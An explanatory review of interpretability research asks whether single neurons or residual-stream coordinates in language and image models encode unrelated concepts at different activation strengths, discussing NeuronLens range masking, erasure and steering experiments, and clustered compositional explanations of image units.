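# Do single neurons carry unrelated meanings at different activation strengths?

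## What a neuron's activation is and what the question asks

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as text or an image, through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. Each layer computes hundreds or thousands of numbers, and researchers call many of these numbers neurons, after the nerve cells that inspired the design. People who want to know what a network has learned often start by asking what a single neuron responds to. Sometimes it responds to one recognizable thing, but often it responds to a strange mix. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Nerve cells in the brain can be just as hard to label.

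A neuron's response also varies in strength, which a list of its triggers leaves out. That neuron might respond weakly to car fronts and strongly to cat faces, in which case you could tell from its exact activation which of the two was in the picture. Researchers disagree about whether neurons separate unrelated meanings this way, partly because they don't all measure the same kind of neuron.

### How a unit gets its value

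"Unit" can mean either one number that a network computes or one nerve cell. A unit's activation is its value on a given input.

The standard artificial neuron takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias. It then passes the total through a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. The simplest common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

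a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A neuron with two inputs might have weights of 1.5 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 3 − 1 − 0.5, so the activation is 1.5. Inputs of 1 and 2 give −1, and because this is negative, the activation is zero. Inputs of 4 and 4 also give 1.5, so an activation of 1.5 doesn't show which pair of inputs produced it. Image networks apply the same weights across the whole picture, and the resulting neurons, one per position, make up a convolutional channel.

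Most language models are transformers, which contain two kinds of numbers that researchers call neurons. One kind, MLP neurons, fits the description above. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Here h is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token (a word or piece of a word). W₁h + b₁ computes all the weighted sums at once, σ is the nonlinearity, and its outputs are the MLP neurons. W₂ then converts them back to the format of h. An MLP neuron therefore takes a new activation at every token. Some newer models, including Llama 3, use a modified block in which activations can also be negative.

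The list h is the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to it, so each coordinate is a running total of what the earlier parts of the model have contributed. In theory these coordinates have no special meaning. An engineer could multiply them by an invertible matrix and reverse the change in the weights that come next, and the model would behave identically even though every coordinate held something else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for units to which this argument doesn't apply because a nonlinearity acts on each one separately, as in an MLP.

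Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that, contrary to the theory, the coordinates do carry special significance in trained models. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, because Adam rescales each coordinate separately. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by randomly rotating the coordinates of language models. When single coordinates of one small model were matched with single coordinates of others, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25 after a full rotation. The drop was tiny but appeared in every pair of models compared. So a question about one residual-stream coordinate isn't meaningless, but it is less well justified than the same question about an MLP neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider,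 Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that concepts do have their own ranges, studies hidden-state coordinates of this sort.

Researchers also study units that the network itself never computes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate tool that they train on a layer's activations, and it rewrites those activations as a sum of a few learned features out of many. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the sum as

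x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where x is the list of activations in the layer and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f, which is zero or positive, measures how much of that pattern is present. Training rewards the tool for reconstructing x accurately and penalises it for large values of f, so most of them stay at zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues examined in detail a run that turned 512 MLP neurons into 4,096 features. In a much larger SAE, trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, as Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, recount. A feature of this kind is usually easier to name than a neuron. It still has an activation that varies, however, so one can ask about its weak and strong values too.

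A nerve cell sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Its firing rate, the number of spikes per second over a chosen period, serves as its activation. To draw a cell's tuning curve, an experimenter varies one property of the stimulus and plots the average firing rate against it. A textbook example is a cell in the primary visual cortex that responds most strongly to edges at a certain angle. Suppose it fires 40 spikes per second for a vertical edge and 20 for an edge tilted 30 degrees to either side. An observer who sees a rate of 20 can't tell which of the two tilted edges was shown, even though the cell has a single, clear meaning.

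Artificial units can also have tuning curves. Olah and colleagues rotated images that activated the curve-detecting neurons of InceptionV1, and found that each neuron's activation gradually fell to zero as that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. But the comparison with nerve cells has limits. Solinsky and Pakhomov object that no single number captures what a spiking cell transmits, and cite work in which simulating one biological neuron took as many as 1,000 artificial ones. A firing rate omits the timing of the spikes, whereas an artificial neuron's activation is all that later layers receive from it.

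### Units that respond to several things

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts, where a concept is any piece of information that recurs across contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the unit must take a large value for both concepts and changing those values must alter the model's behaviour on both. A neuron that responds weakly to one concept and strongly to another would not meet this definition, so the question about activation strength requires the looser one.

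In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units. It represents each feature as a direction, which is a pattern across many units, and these directions overlap. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture.

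Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues show this with a toy network that has a single on-or-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The network has a lower loss if the neuron fires for two of the features than if it fires for only one (about 0.7 against 0.8). Finding a polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence about how the network stores its features.

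In neuroscience, a nerve cell has mixed selectivity when its firing depends on several task variables at once. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports such cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that compared two numbers. Some cells' firing depended on the combination of the number and the animal's same-or-different decision. The mixing is linear if the variables' effects add. If two variables each add 10 spikes per second on their own, a linear cell adds 20 when both are present, while a nonlinear cell might add 50 or none.

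A linear probe is a weighted sum over many units that researchers train to detect one concept. To build a probe for truth, they run a model on statements labelled true or false, record its residual stream, and fit the weights so that the sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. De Varda and colleagues list the truth of factual statements among the properties that earlier researchers found along a single direction in the residual stream. A probe can work even if no single coordinate carries the concept.

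### Three claims about strength

Suppose an MLP neuron in a language model has an activation of zero on most text, about 1.5 on average on sports news, and about 5 on average on articles about computer chip makers. Researchers commonly name a neuron after the inputs that activate it most, so they would label this one "chip makers" and might never see the sports stories. "The neuron sorts its meanings by strength" could mean three things, each a stronger claim than the last.

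The weakest claim is that a neuron's average activation differs between concepts. To check it, a researcher gathers many inputs that carry a concept and records the neuron's activation on each. These values form the concept-conditioned distribution. For the imagined neuron, the sports and chip-maker distributions have different means, so the claim holds. But with enough data, almost every neuron would pass this test, because two unrelated collections of articles rarely produce exactly the same mean activation.

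A stronger claim is that the distributions barely overlap, so that the value identifies the concept. The usual measure is separation (d′), the distance between two means in standard deviations. If both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5, the separation is 7, and a cut-off halfway between the means almost never confuses the two subjects. With a standard deviation of 3.5 the separation is only 1. The means are just where they were, yet the same cut-off now gets about three articles in ten wrong. (The bell curves are a convenience. A ReLU neuron can't go below zero, so its real distributions would be lopsided.)

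Even if a neuron's activations for sports and chips are well separated, neither concept necessarily has a range to itself, because the neuron also processes text on many other subjects. An activation range is an interval of a unit's values, and the natural choice for sports here is 1 to 2. Suppose that one text in a hundred is sports news and that every such text falls in that range. If just 2 percent of all other texts fall there too, the range contains about three texts in a hundred, and only one of them is about sports. If the claim is true, almost all texts with activations between 1 and 2 should be about sports.

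This difficulty is familiar in neuroscience. *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* notes that prefrontal cells with mixed selectivity encode several variables at once, so a given spiking rate does not unambiguously indicate the state of any one of them.

The third claim is that later parts of the network treat the ranges differently. A researcher can sort activations into ranges that the model never distinguishes. Zhao (2026) similarly warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a probe may correlate with a concept the model doesn't use. An MLP neuron's direct output doesn't distinguish the ranges. The neuron adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so an activation of 5 adds about three times as much of the same pattern as an activation of 1.5.

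Any difference in kind has to come from a nonlinearity further on. Picking out the strong range is easy. A later ReLU neuron that reads this one with a weight of 1 and a bias of −3 stays silent at 1.5 and takes the value 2 at 5. Picking out the weak range takes more machinery, since the response has to rise and then fall again. Three ReLU neurons can manage it together:

ReLU(a − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(a − 1.5) + ReLU(a − 2.5)

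At a = 1.5 this sum equals 1, and at a = 5 it is 4.5 − 7 + 2.5, which is zero. A network could learn such an arrangement, but experiments are needed to find out whether real networks do. For a neuron like the imagined one, a researcher could take a sports article, force the activation from 1.5 up to 5, and see what the model predicts next. If the two ranges have different meanings for the rest of the network, the predictions should shift towards semiconductors. If not, they should move further in the direction the neuron was already pushing them.

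Researchers have given four main answers to the question. The range view holds that unrelated concepts occupy different activation ranges of the same neuron, as in the imagined example. The degree view holds that stronger activation means more of one theme or a more specific case of it. The sports stories must then share something with the articles on chip makers, perhaps talk of rivals and results, and the chip maker articles must have more of it. The superposition view treats the activation as a sum of overlapping features, so a 5 may come from chip makers alone or from several weaker features that coincide, and no range belongs to one concept. The population view holds that meaning can be read only from many neurons together, so we can learn little from a 5 on one neuron, even if it is measured perfectly.

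## The view that each concept has its own range of activation

On the range view, you can identify which concept produced a unit's activation from its exact value. Someone who wants to remove one concept from a network could then edit only the values that belong to it. Haider and colleagues have developed this idea in the most detail, with a method they call NeuronLens. In a 2025 preprint, they describe activation ranges as "the true fundamental unit of interpretability", more basic than the neuron. In the more cautious 2026 version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they still report distributions with "minimal overlap" in the abstract, but now hypothesize that working with ranges allows more precise edits.

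### The units and the concepts

The "neurons" here are coordinates of the residual stream. GPT-2 has 768 of them at each layer and Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072. Haider and colleagues take most of their measurements at the penultimate layer, which in GPT-2 is the last of its twelve blocks, just before the output. They record one value per coordinate for each text. In GPT-2 and Llama, they take it from the final token, where the model is about to write its answer. In BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once, they take it from a special token that represents the whole text.

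The concepts are the labels of standard text-classification datasets. AG-News sorts news stories into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Emotions covers six feelings, and DBPedia-14 covers fourteen kinds of encyclopedia entry, such as companies. IMDB and SST2 divide film reviews into positive and negative. Haider and colleagues also list DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, among their models, but the main erasure results cover only BERT, GPT-2, and Llama. They trained GPT-2 further on each dataset, with a new token for every label, and used versions of BERT that others had already trained on these tasks. They gave Llama only a few solved examples in its prompt and kept 2,000 texts per label that it had classified correctly.

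This setting favors the range view more than ordinary text would. Every story in AG-News has exactly one label, so a coordinate never has to represent sports and business at once. The labels are also alternative answers to the same question, unlike the citations and Korean text that share a neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model. The experiments therefore test whether a coordinate can distinguish the possible labels just before the model outputs one.

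### How NeuronLens sets a range

Haider and colleagues first choose coordinates for each label. They average the absolute value of every coordinate over the texts with that label and keep the coordinates with the highest averages, usually the top 30 or 50 percent. They use absolute values because a large negative activation can matter as much as a large positive one.

They also tried two other rankings. Zeroing the top 30 percent of GPT-2's coordinates under their preferred ranking lowered accuracy on the target emotion by 0.735 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The drop was 0.524 when they ranked coordinates by differences between the labels' means, and only 0.052 when they ranked them by the weights of a linear probe.

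The preferred ranking selects coordinates with large values, whether or not those values differ between labels. On IMDB, the top 30 percent of coordinates for positive reviews and for negative reviews overlapped by more than 60 percent. Haider and colleagues interpret this overlap as a high degree of polysemanticity, but a coordinate that is large on every text would also appear in both lists.

For each chosen coordinate and each concept, they then compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the concept-conditioned distribution. The concept's range is

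[μ − τσ, μ + τσ], with τ = 2.5

If the distribution is a bell curve, this range contains about 98.8 percent of the concept's texts. To erase the concept, NeuronLens sets each chosen coordinate to zero as the model runs if its value falls inside the range, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 10 on sports stories and 14 on business stories, with a standard deviation of 2 for each. The sports range runs from 5 to 15, so NeuronLens would set a value of 12 to zero and leave a value of 17 unchanged. The separation (d′) is 2, and the two curves would look clearly different on a plot, but about 69 percent of business stories have values below 15, and NeuronLens would set those values to zero too. For 95 percent of business stories to be unaffected, the separation would have to be slightly more than 4. The formula uses only the target concept's own distribution,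 so the ranges of two concepts can overlap.

Haider and colleagues tested other widths for the range on GPT-2 with AG-News. At τ = 0.3, the model still classified 90 percent of the target texts correctly. Accuracy on those texts fell to 61 percent at τ = 2.4 and barely changed at larger values. Accuracy on the other labels fell from 93 percent at τ = 2.4 to 88 percent at τ = 4.5. A value near 2.5 is therefore sensible for this model.

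### What the distributions look like

Plots of GPT-2's activations on AG-News give the range view its most direct support. For the highest-ranking coordinates, the activations for the four labels form distinct humps with limited overlap. The humps overlap more for middling coordinates and most for the lowest-ranking ones. But a high rank doesn't guarantee separation. Coordinates 480 and 675 are both in the top 5 percent for all four labels, yet the humps are partly separate for 480 and lie on top of one another for 675.

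Haider and colleagues also checked whether the distributions are close to bell curves, since otherwise a mean and a standard deviation would describe them badly. They used three measures:

- Skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution. The averages for GPT-2 were within 0.01 of zero on all five datasets.
- Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and equals 3 for a bell curve. The averages ran from 3.02 on Emotions to 3.94 on DBPedia-14.
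- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the share of values below each point and finds the largest gap from the share that a bell curve would have there. Haider and colleagues passed a coordinate if the gap was at most 0.1. Between 94 and 100 percent of coordinates passed, depending on the dataset.

The last test is lenient enough that a completely flat distribution would pass, since it never differs from a bell curve by more than about 0.06. Such a distribution would have a kurtosis of 1.8, though, so the second measure suggests that these shapes are not typical here. Averaging the skewness can also hide asymmetry, because coordinates that lean left cancel out those that lean right. Even perfect bell curves would not be enough to support the range view, because all four curves of coordinate 675 could pass these tests without helping us identify a story's topic.

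For two of Llama's coordinates, Haider and colleagues took ten texts from the bottom, middle and top of a label's range and asked another language model, Gemini Pro, what each group had in common. Coordinate 1525 has a range for science and technology. Stories in the middle are about microprocessors from IBM, AMD and Arm. Stories at the bottom are about mice that a single altered gene turned into long-distance runners, and about soldiers voting by e-mail, which Gemini linked to sports and world news. Stories at the top are about wireless pricing plans and a phone company's share price, which Gemini linked to business. The business range of coordinate 2587 starts with a story headed "Put Me in, Coach!", about a leather-goods company joining a stock index. It continues through bank takeovers and company earnings to chip and software firms.

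These examples are appealing but weak evidence. Gemini was given the labels and the part of the range each group came from, which could have led it to the neighbouring topics it reported. The stories at both ends of the range are also still about technology in the first example and still about business in the second. The degree view would also predict a topic that shades gradually into its neighbours.

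### Erasing one concept and sparing the rest

The main test is erasure, which, if perfect, would make the model get every text with the target label wrong and leave its answers on all other texts unchanged. Haider and colleagues compared their range masking with the usual method, which sets the chosen coordinates to zero whatever their values. The table gives the accuracy lost, averaged over labels after leaving out extreme values.

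| Model and share masked | Dataset | Target label, whole coordinates | Target label, ranges only | Other labels, whole coordinates | Other labels, ranges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 50% | AG-News | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.155 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2, 50% | Emotions | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.103 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2, 50% | DBPedia-14 | 0.810 | 0.782 | 0.154 | 0.015 |
| Llama, 30% | AG-News | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.660 | 0.484 |
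| Llama, 30% | Emotions | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.696 | 0.594 |
| Llama, 30% | DBPedia-14 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.663 |

(The GPT-2 figures for Emotions also appear in the comparison of rankings, where the stated share is 30 percent, so one of the two shares is probably a slip.)

The strongest result for the range view is from GPT-2 on DBPedia-14. Range masking destroyed the target label almost as thoroughly as the cruder method and did about a tenth of the damage to the other thirteen. The Llama result on the same dataset supports the view much less. Range masking again did less harm than the cruder method, but the other labels still lost 0.663, so trying to erase one label wrecked most of the others. Neither method had much effect on BERT on DBPedia-14, where the target lost 0.028 and 0.015 even with half the coordinates masked.

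Some results show no advantage for masking ranges over masking whole coordinates. The two methods nearly tied on the IMDB film reviews, which have only two labels. When Haider and colleagues erased one label from Llama, the other lost 0.515 with whole coordinates masked and 0.502 with ranges masked. On AG-News, GPT-2's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the correct label, fell more for the other labels with ranges masked (0.223) than with whole coordinates masked (0.163).

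No single coordinate produced any of these effects. Thirty percent of Llama's coordinates is more than 900, so the experiment tests many ranges together. Range masking also changes fewer values by construction, so it would be somewhat less disruptive even if the network didn't use the ranges.

Haider and colleagues then tested how erasure affects Llama's general abilities. They measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next token. Llama's perplexity was 7.0 before erasure, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Erasing an AG-News label raised perplexity to 12.8 when they masked whole coordinates, but only to 8.0 when they masked ranges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, masking whole coordinates lowered the score from 0.53 to 0.51, while masking ranges left it at 0.53.

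The low perplexity may be partly due to the ranges being measured just before Llama names a story's topic. In the middle of ordinary text, many coordinates may take values outside those ranges, so the mask would leave them unchanged. Perplexity would then stay low even if the ranges for sports and business were identical.

In further experiments, Haider and colleagues replaced topic labels with small grammatical choices, such as whether the next word is "he" or "they". They collected 500 passages for each choice and masked the top 20 percent of Llama's coordinates. When they masked whole coordinates to erase "they", accuracy fell by 0.50 on "they" and by 0.40 on the other pronouns. With range masking, it fell by 0.61 on "they" and by 0.09 on the others. For the full stop, range masking reduced the loss to other punctuation from 0.55 to 0.14, but it also erased the target less completely.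 These experiments are closer to everyday language modelling, but the concept is still the token that the model is about to produce.

### Earlier layers and gentler edits

The distributions are roughly bell-shaped at every layer of GPT-2, although only 79 percent of coordinates pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the first layer. The distributions for the four AG-News labels coincide in the early layers, begin to move apart around layers 5 and 6, and are furthest apart near the output.

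Erasure follows the same pattern. With 20 percent of coordinates masked on Emotions, range masking at layer 3 did about as much damage to the other emotions as to the target. At layer 12, the target lost about 0.57, while the others lost 0.060 with whole coordinates masked and 0.045 with ranges masked. At layer 10, the usual ordering reversed. Averaged over the six emotions, the others lost about 0.23 with ranges masked and 0.14 with whole coordinates masked, even though range masking changes fewer values. One possible reason is that zeroing a coordinate on some inputs but not others creates combinations of values that the later layers do not normally receive.

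The evidence for separate ranges is strongest right before the model answers. The model computes its output directly from the coordinates at that stage, so a coordinate that helps to choose between labels should take different values for different labels. The experiments provide much weaker evidence that the network keeps concepts in separate ranges while it is still working out the answer.

Zeroing is a blunt edit, and Haider and colleagues also tried softer ones. The simplest, dampening, multiplies each value by a constant smaller than one. Their own variant, adaptive dampening, makes the multiplier depend on the position of the activation x within the range:

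new value = β · |x − μ| / (2.5σ) · x, with β = 0.5

In the earlier example, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 10 becomes 0. An activation of 12.5 is halfway to the edge, so it is multiplied by 0.25 and becomes about 3.1. An activation of 15, at the edge, becomes 7.5. The method suppresses the most typical values most strongly, on the assumption that values near the edge are more likely to belong to something else.

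For Llama on DBPedia-14, three of these edits weaken the target by the same amount, about 0.7 on average over the fourteen labels, so their side effects can be compared fairly. The other labels lose 0.32 when the edit dampens whole coordinates, 0.23 when it dampens only values in the range, and 0.19 with adaptive dampening. Perplexity rises by 2.9 to 3.7 points when whole coordinates are dampened and by 0.4 to 0.6 with adaptive dampening. This comparison supports the range view better than the zeroing results do, though the improvement is moderate.

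### Comparison with steering and sparse autoencoders

A researcher can also treat a concept as a direction, instead of picking out ranges one coordinate at a time. Activation steering takes the average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. Haider and colleagues used a negative multiple to push Llama away from each AG-News label at layer 14. They compared this with range masking on all coordinates, using a narrower range of τ = 1.

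| AG-News label | Target loss, steering | Target loss, range masking | Loss to other labels, steering | Loss to other labels, range masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.033 | 0.950 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Sports | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.011 | 0.338 |
| Business | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.350 | 0.287 |
| Science and technology | 0.983 | 0.887 | 0.033 | 0.392 |

Steering failed on world news, which Haider and colleagues take to mean that the concept has no clear steering direction. They describe the two methods as comparable on the other labels, but steering was far more selective for sports and technology, where it removed the label almost completely and left the others nearly untouched. Range masking raised perplexity less, by 0.6 to 0.7 points compared with 0.9 to 1.4 for steering. In a preliminary test, they combined the two methods by steering a coordinate only when its value was in the target's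 range. This cut the rise in perplexity by more than half for every target label, while damage to the other labels decreased for two targets and increased for two.

Haider and colleagues also applied ranges to SAE features. They used Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with published SAEs, and masked the strongest features for each DBPedia-14 label. In the larger SAE, which has about 65,000 features, they masked 59 per label. Masking these features entirely lowered accuracy on the other labels by 0.175 and raised perplexity by 6.2. Masking them only within their ranges lowered accuracy on the other labels by 0.098 and raised perplexity by 0.3. Both methods reduced confidence in the target label by 0.24. Haider and colleagues conclude that SAE features are not strictly limited to one meaning either, and that ranges could refine them.

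The NeuronLens paper acknowledges two limitations. The method can't completely disentangle the concepts in a coordinate, because their distributions still partly overlap, and most of the results come from the penultimate layer. The first limitation is hard to reconcile with the "minimal overlap" described in the abstract, especially since the paper's own table shows heavy overlap between many pairs of concepts.

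### Later tests of the method

The closest re-test is *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026), by a team that shares three members with the original one. They ran range masking on Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. They scored each method by its selectivity, which is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the drop on the other concepts.

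On Gemma's own coordinates, range masking mostly lost its advantage over whole-coordinate masking. Selectivity was 0.168 for ranges and 0.169 for whole coordinates on DBPedia-14, and 0.081 and 0.096 on AG-News. Of the five datasets, only the part-of-speech dataset showed a clear gain (0.151 against 0.115). The appendix to the preprint, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), reports that the other labels on DBPedia-14 lost 0.189 under range masking and 0.194 under whole-coordinate masking, so restricting the edit to a range barely reduced their loss. The most likely reason is that nearly all their activations on the masked coordinates were inside the target's range.

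However, perplexity rose by only 0.7 points with ranges, against 10.9 with whole coordinates. This combination fits the less favorable explanation of Llama's perplexity, since the ranges on Gemma seem to distinguish labelled texts from ordinary text better than they distinguish one label from another. The DeepSeek-R1 results supported the range view more strongly. Selectivity on AG-News was 0.174 with ranges and 0.115 with whole coordinates, and the gains on other datasets were smaller.

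Evidence from other groups is less direct. Ernst et al. (2026) found that changing single neurons in language models has substantial nonlinear effects on the output, but a neuron with only one meaning could also have such effects.

Fereidouni and colleagues also measured how distinct the concepts' distributions are, with a score that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The average score was between 0.31 and 0.41 for Gemma's coordinates, depending on the dataset, and between 0.45 and 0.71 for the features of one large SAE. Edits that took account of an activation's value, or of how well a unit distinguished the concept, were more selective where the score was higher (the correlation was 0.77). The correlation was weaker for masking whole units (0.66).

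Their replacement for range masking drops the fixed boundary between "belongs to the concept" and "doesn't". For an activation x, they estimate how common that value is under each concept in the dataset, and compute the probability that it came from the target c:

π(x) = f_c(x) / (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_k(x))

Here each f is the height of one concept's distribution at x. If the activation lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the target concept's mean, the method, called attenuation via posterior probabilities, multiplies it by 1 − π(x). When all curves except sports and business are negligible, a quarter of the activation remains where the sports curve is three times as high as the business curve (π = 0.75), and half remains where the two curves cross.

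On Gemma with AG-News, this method lowered the target's score by 0.356 and the other labels' scores by 0.008, whereas range masking lowered them by 0.276 and 0.194. On DBPedia-14 it affected the other labels just as little, but it lowered the target's score by only 0.126 and was less selective than range masking. The AG-News result shows that activation strength carries information about the topic, even in a model where fixed ranges hardly helped. But the method uses that information by treating each activation value as evidence for some concepts over others, and most values are evidence for several concepts at once.

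## The view that strength marks degree and not kind

The degree view and the range view both predict that a unit's average activation will differ between concepts. But if a unit responds weakly to concept A and strongly to concept B, the degree view requires A to be a diluted or more general form of B, while the range view allows them to be unrelated.

To tell the views apart, researchers have to describe what a neuron responds to at every activation strength. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) point out that most methods describe only its highest activations. They found that a neuron's effect on the network's output is spread fairly evenly across all inputs, so these methods miss much of what it does.

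### Labels from the strongest activations

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming of convolutional channels in image networks. They combined several image datasets that mark where objects, parts, materials and colours appear, mostly down to the pixel. For each channel, they found the activation value it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of image positions, then looked for the concept that best overlaps the regions above that value. A channel can pass their test for several concepts, but they kept only the top-ranked one. The label therefore does not reflect the other concepts that passed or the weaker activations at the remaining 99.5 percent of positions.

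Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the 0.5 percent threshold but replaced single labels with formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The best single label for one unit was "bullring", but a ten-term formula showed that the unit responds to most kinds of sports field and court. Mu and Andreas read the ten-term formulas of 128 random units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, a network trained to recognize types of scene, and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31 percent were polysemantic.

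A formula can seem to list unrelated things that in fact share a feature. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the pictures all contained vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. Mu and Andreas put 28 of their 88 meaningful units in this category. Another ten had formulas that picked out a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue, which they called specialization. Specialization resembles what the degree view predicts, but they found it entirely within the top 0.5 percent of activations, so it doesn't show what the same units do at lower strengths.

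### Five ranges for every unit

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to the rest of the activations. Unlike Haider and colleagues, who compute the range for a given concept, they start from ranges and search for concepts. They collect all of a unit's non-zero activations on the labelled images and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split them into five groups of similar values. The lowest and highest values in each group set the limits of an activation range. For each range, they search for the formula of up to three concepts that best overlaps the pixels in that range. The earlier search took about an hour per unit for the top range alone. They found a shortcut that cut this to less than two minutes, which made it practical to label all five.

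The measure of overlap, which the earlier studies also used, is intersection over union:

IoU(L) = Σ |M(x) ∩ S(x, L)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ S(x, L)|

For an image x, M(x) is the set of pixels where the unit's activation lies in the range, and S(x, L) is the set of pixels that fit the formula L. The sums run over all images. If a range covers 1,000 pixels and streets cover 2,000, with 300 in both, the union is 2,700 pixels and the score is 0.11. Real scores are often this low. For ResNet18, the average fell from 0.27 in the lowest range to 0.09 in the highest.

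The lowest range has the best score because its labels are usually mixtures of colours and backgrounds, such as "black OR blue OR grey", which cover large parts of almost every picture. La Rosa and colleagues found the same few labels on many units. When they ran the method on untrained networks, all five ranges received labels of this kind. They therefore call them default labels, the ones the search returns when the activations don't follow any concept. The table shows how often each range received one, among 128 random units in each network.

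| Activation range | ResNet18 (with ReLU) | DenseNet161 (without ReLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% |

The DenseNet161 layer that La Rosa and colleagues studied has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative and values near zero fall in the middle ranges. Default labels are most common there too. In both networks, activations close to zero are therefore the hardest to name. This counts against any version of the range view in which the weakest responses have a meaning of their own. These activations still affect the output, though. Masking the lowest range in ResNet18 changed 9.7 percent of predictions, compared with 11.6 to 13.8 percent for each of the other four ranges.

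Above the default labels, the labels often became more specific as activation increased, which the study calls progressive specialisation. Lower ranges have general labels such as buildings or sky, and higher ranges have labels for particular objects. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets throughout, but in increasingly narrow contexts. This pattern is the study's clearest support for the degree view.

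Part of the pattern may come from the measurement. La Rosa and colleagues noticed that the weaker activations often lie around the object that produces the strongest ones. A late convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the picture has pixels, so they had to stretch its activations to fit by interpolation, which fills the space around each peak with intermediate values. A unit that responded only to cars would then appear to respond moderately to the road beneath them, and so would seem to specialise in "road" at medium strength and "car" at high strength.

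Other units are harder to reconcile with the degree view. The labels for unit 368 include windmills, closets and amusement parks, each in a different range. La Rosa and colleagues lean towards the range view, and explain their results by the hypothesis that neurons recognize "different concepts at different *activation levels*". But their labels fit too loosely to establish this. In the top three ranges of ResNet18, the label covers an average of only 22 to 33 percent of the pixels in the range, and 15 to 18 percent of the pixels that fit the label have activations in that range. If each concept had its own range, both shares would be high.

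The ranges are also partly a product of the method, because K-means returns five groups when set to find five, even if the activations are spread out smoothly. La Rosa (2024) tried up to 15 groups per unit in his thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, and found that about 75 percent of the labels were repeats from neighbouring ranges. A unit that responded to many concepts at different strengths should have produced more new labels as the ranges became finer.

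### Why the share of polysemantic units rises from 31 to 85 percent

La Rosa and colleagues also judged 128 random units by hand. They found that about 15 percent responded to related concepts across all five activation ranges, and about 85 percent were polysemantic. At face value, this counts against the degree view, since most units would respond to something unrelated to their main theme at some strength.

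But a unit with five labels has more chances to fail than a unit with one. Suppose that each range had the same 31 percent chance of an unrelated concept that Mu and Andreas found at the top, and that the ranges were independent. The share of units that failed at least once would be

1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84

This is almost exactly the reported figure, without assuming that the weaker ranges are any more mixed than the strongest one. The calculation is rough, because ranges of the same unit are unlikely to be independent. The formulas here had three terms instead of ten, which leaves less room for an unrelated concept, but the five labels also had to be related to one another, which makes failure more likely.

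Default labels could have inflated the figure too. If "black OR blue OR sky" in the lowest range counted as unrelated to "street" in a higher one, nearly every unit would count as polysemantic. The 2023 paper doesn't address this, but La Rosa says in the thesis that the default labels were left out. On average, about 1.3 of the five ranges have such labels, and the same calculation with the remaining 3.7 gives about 75 percent.

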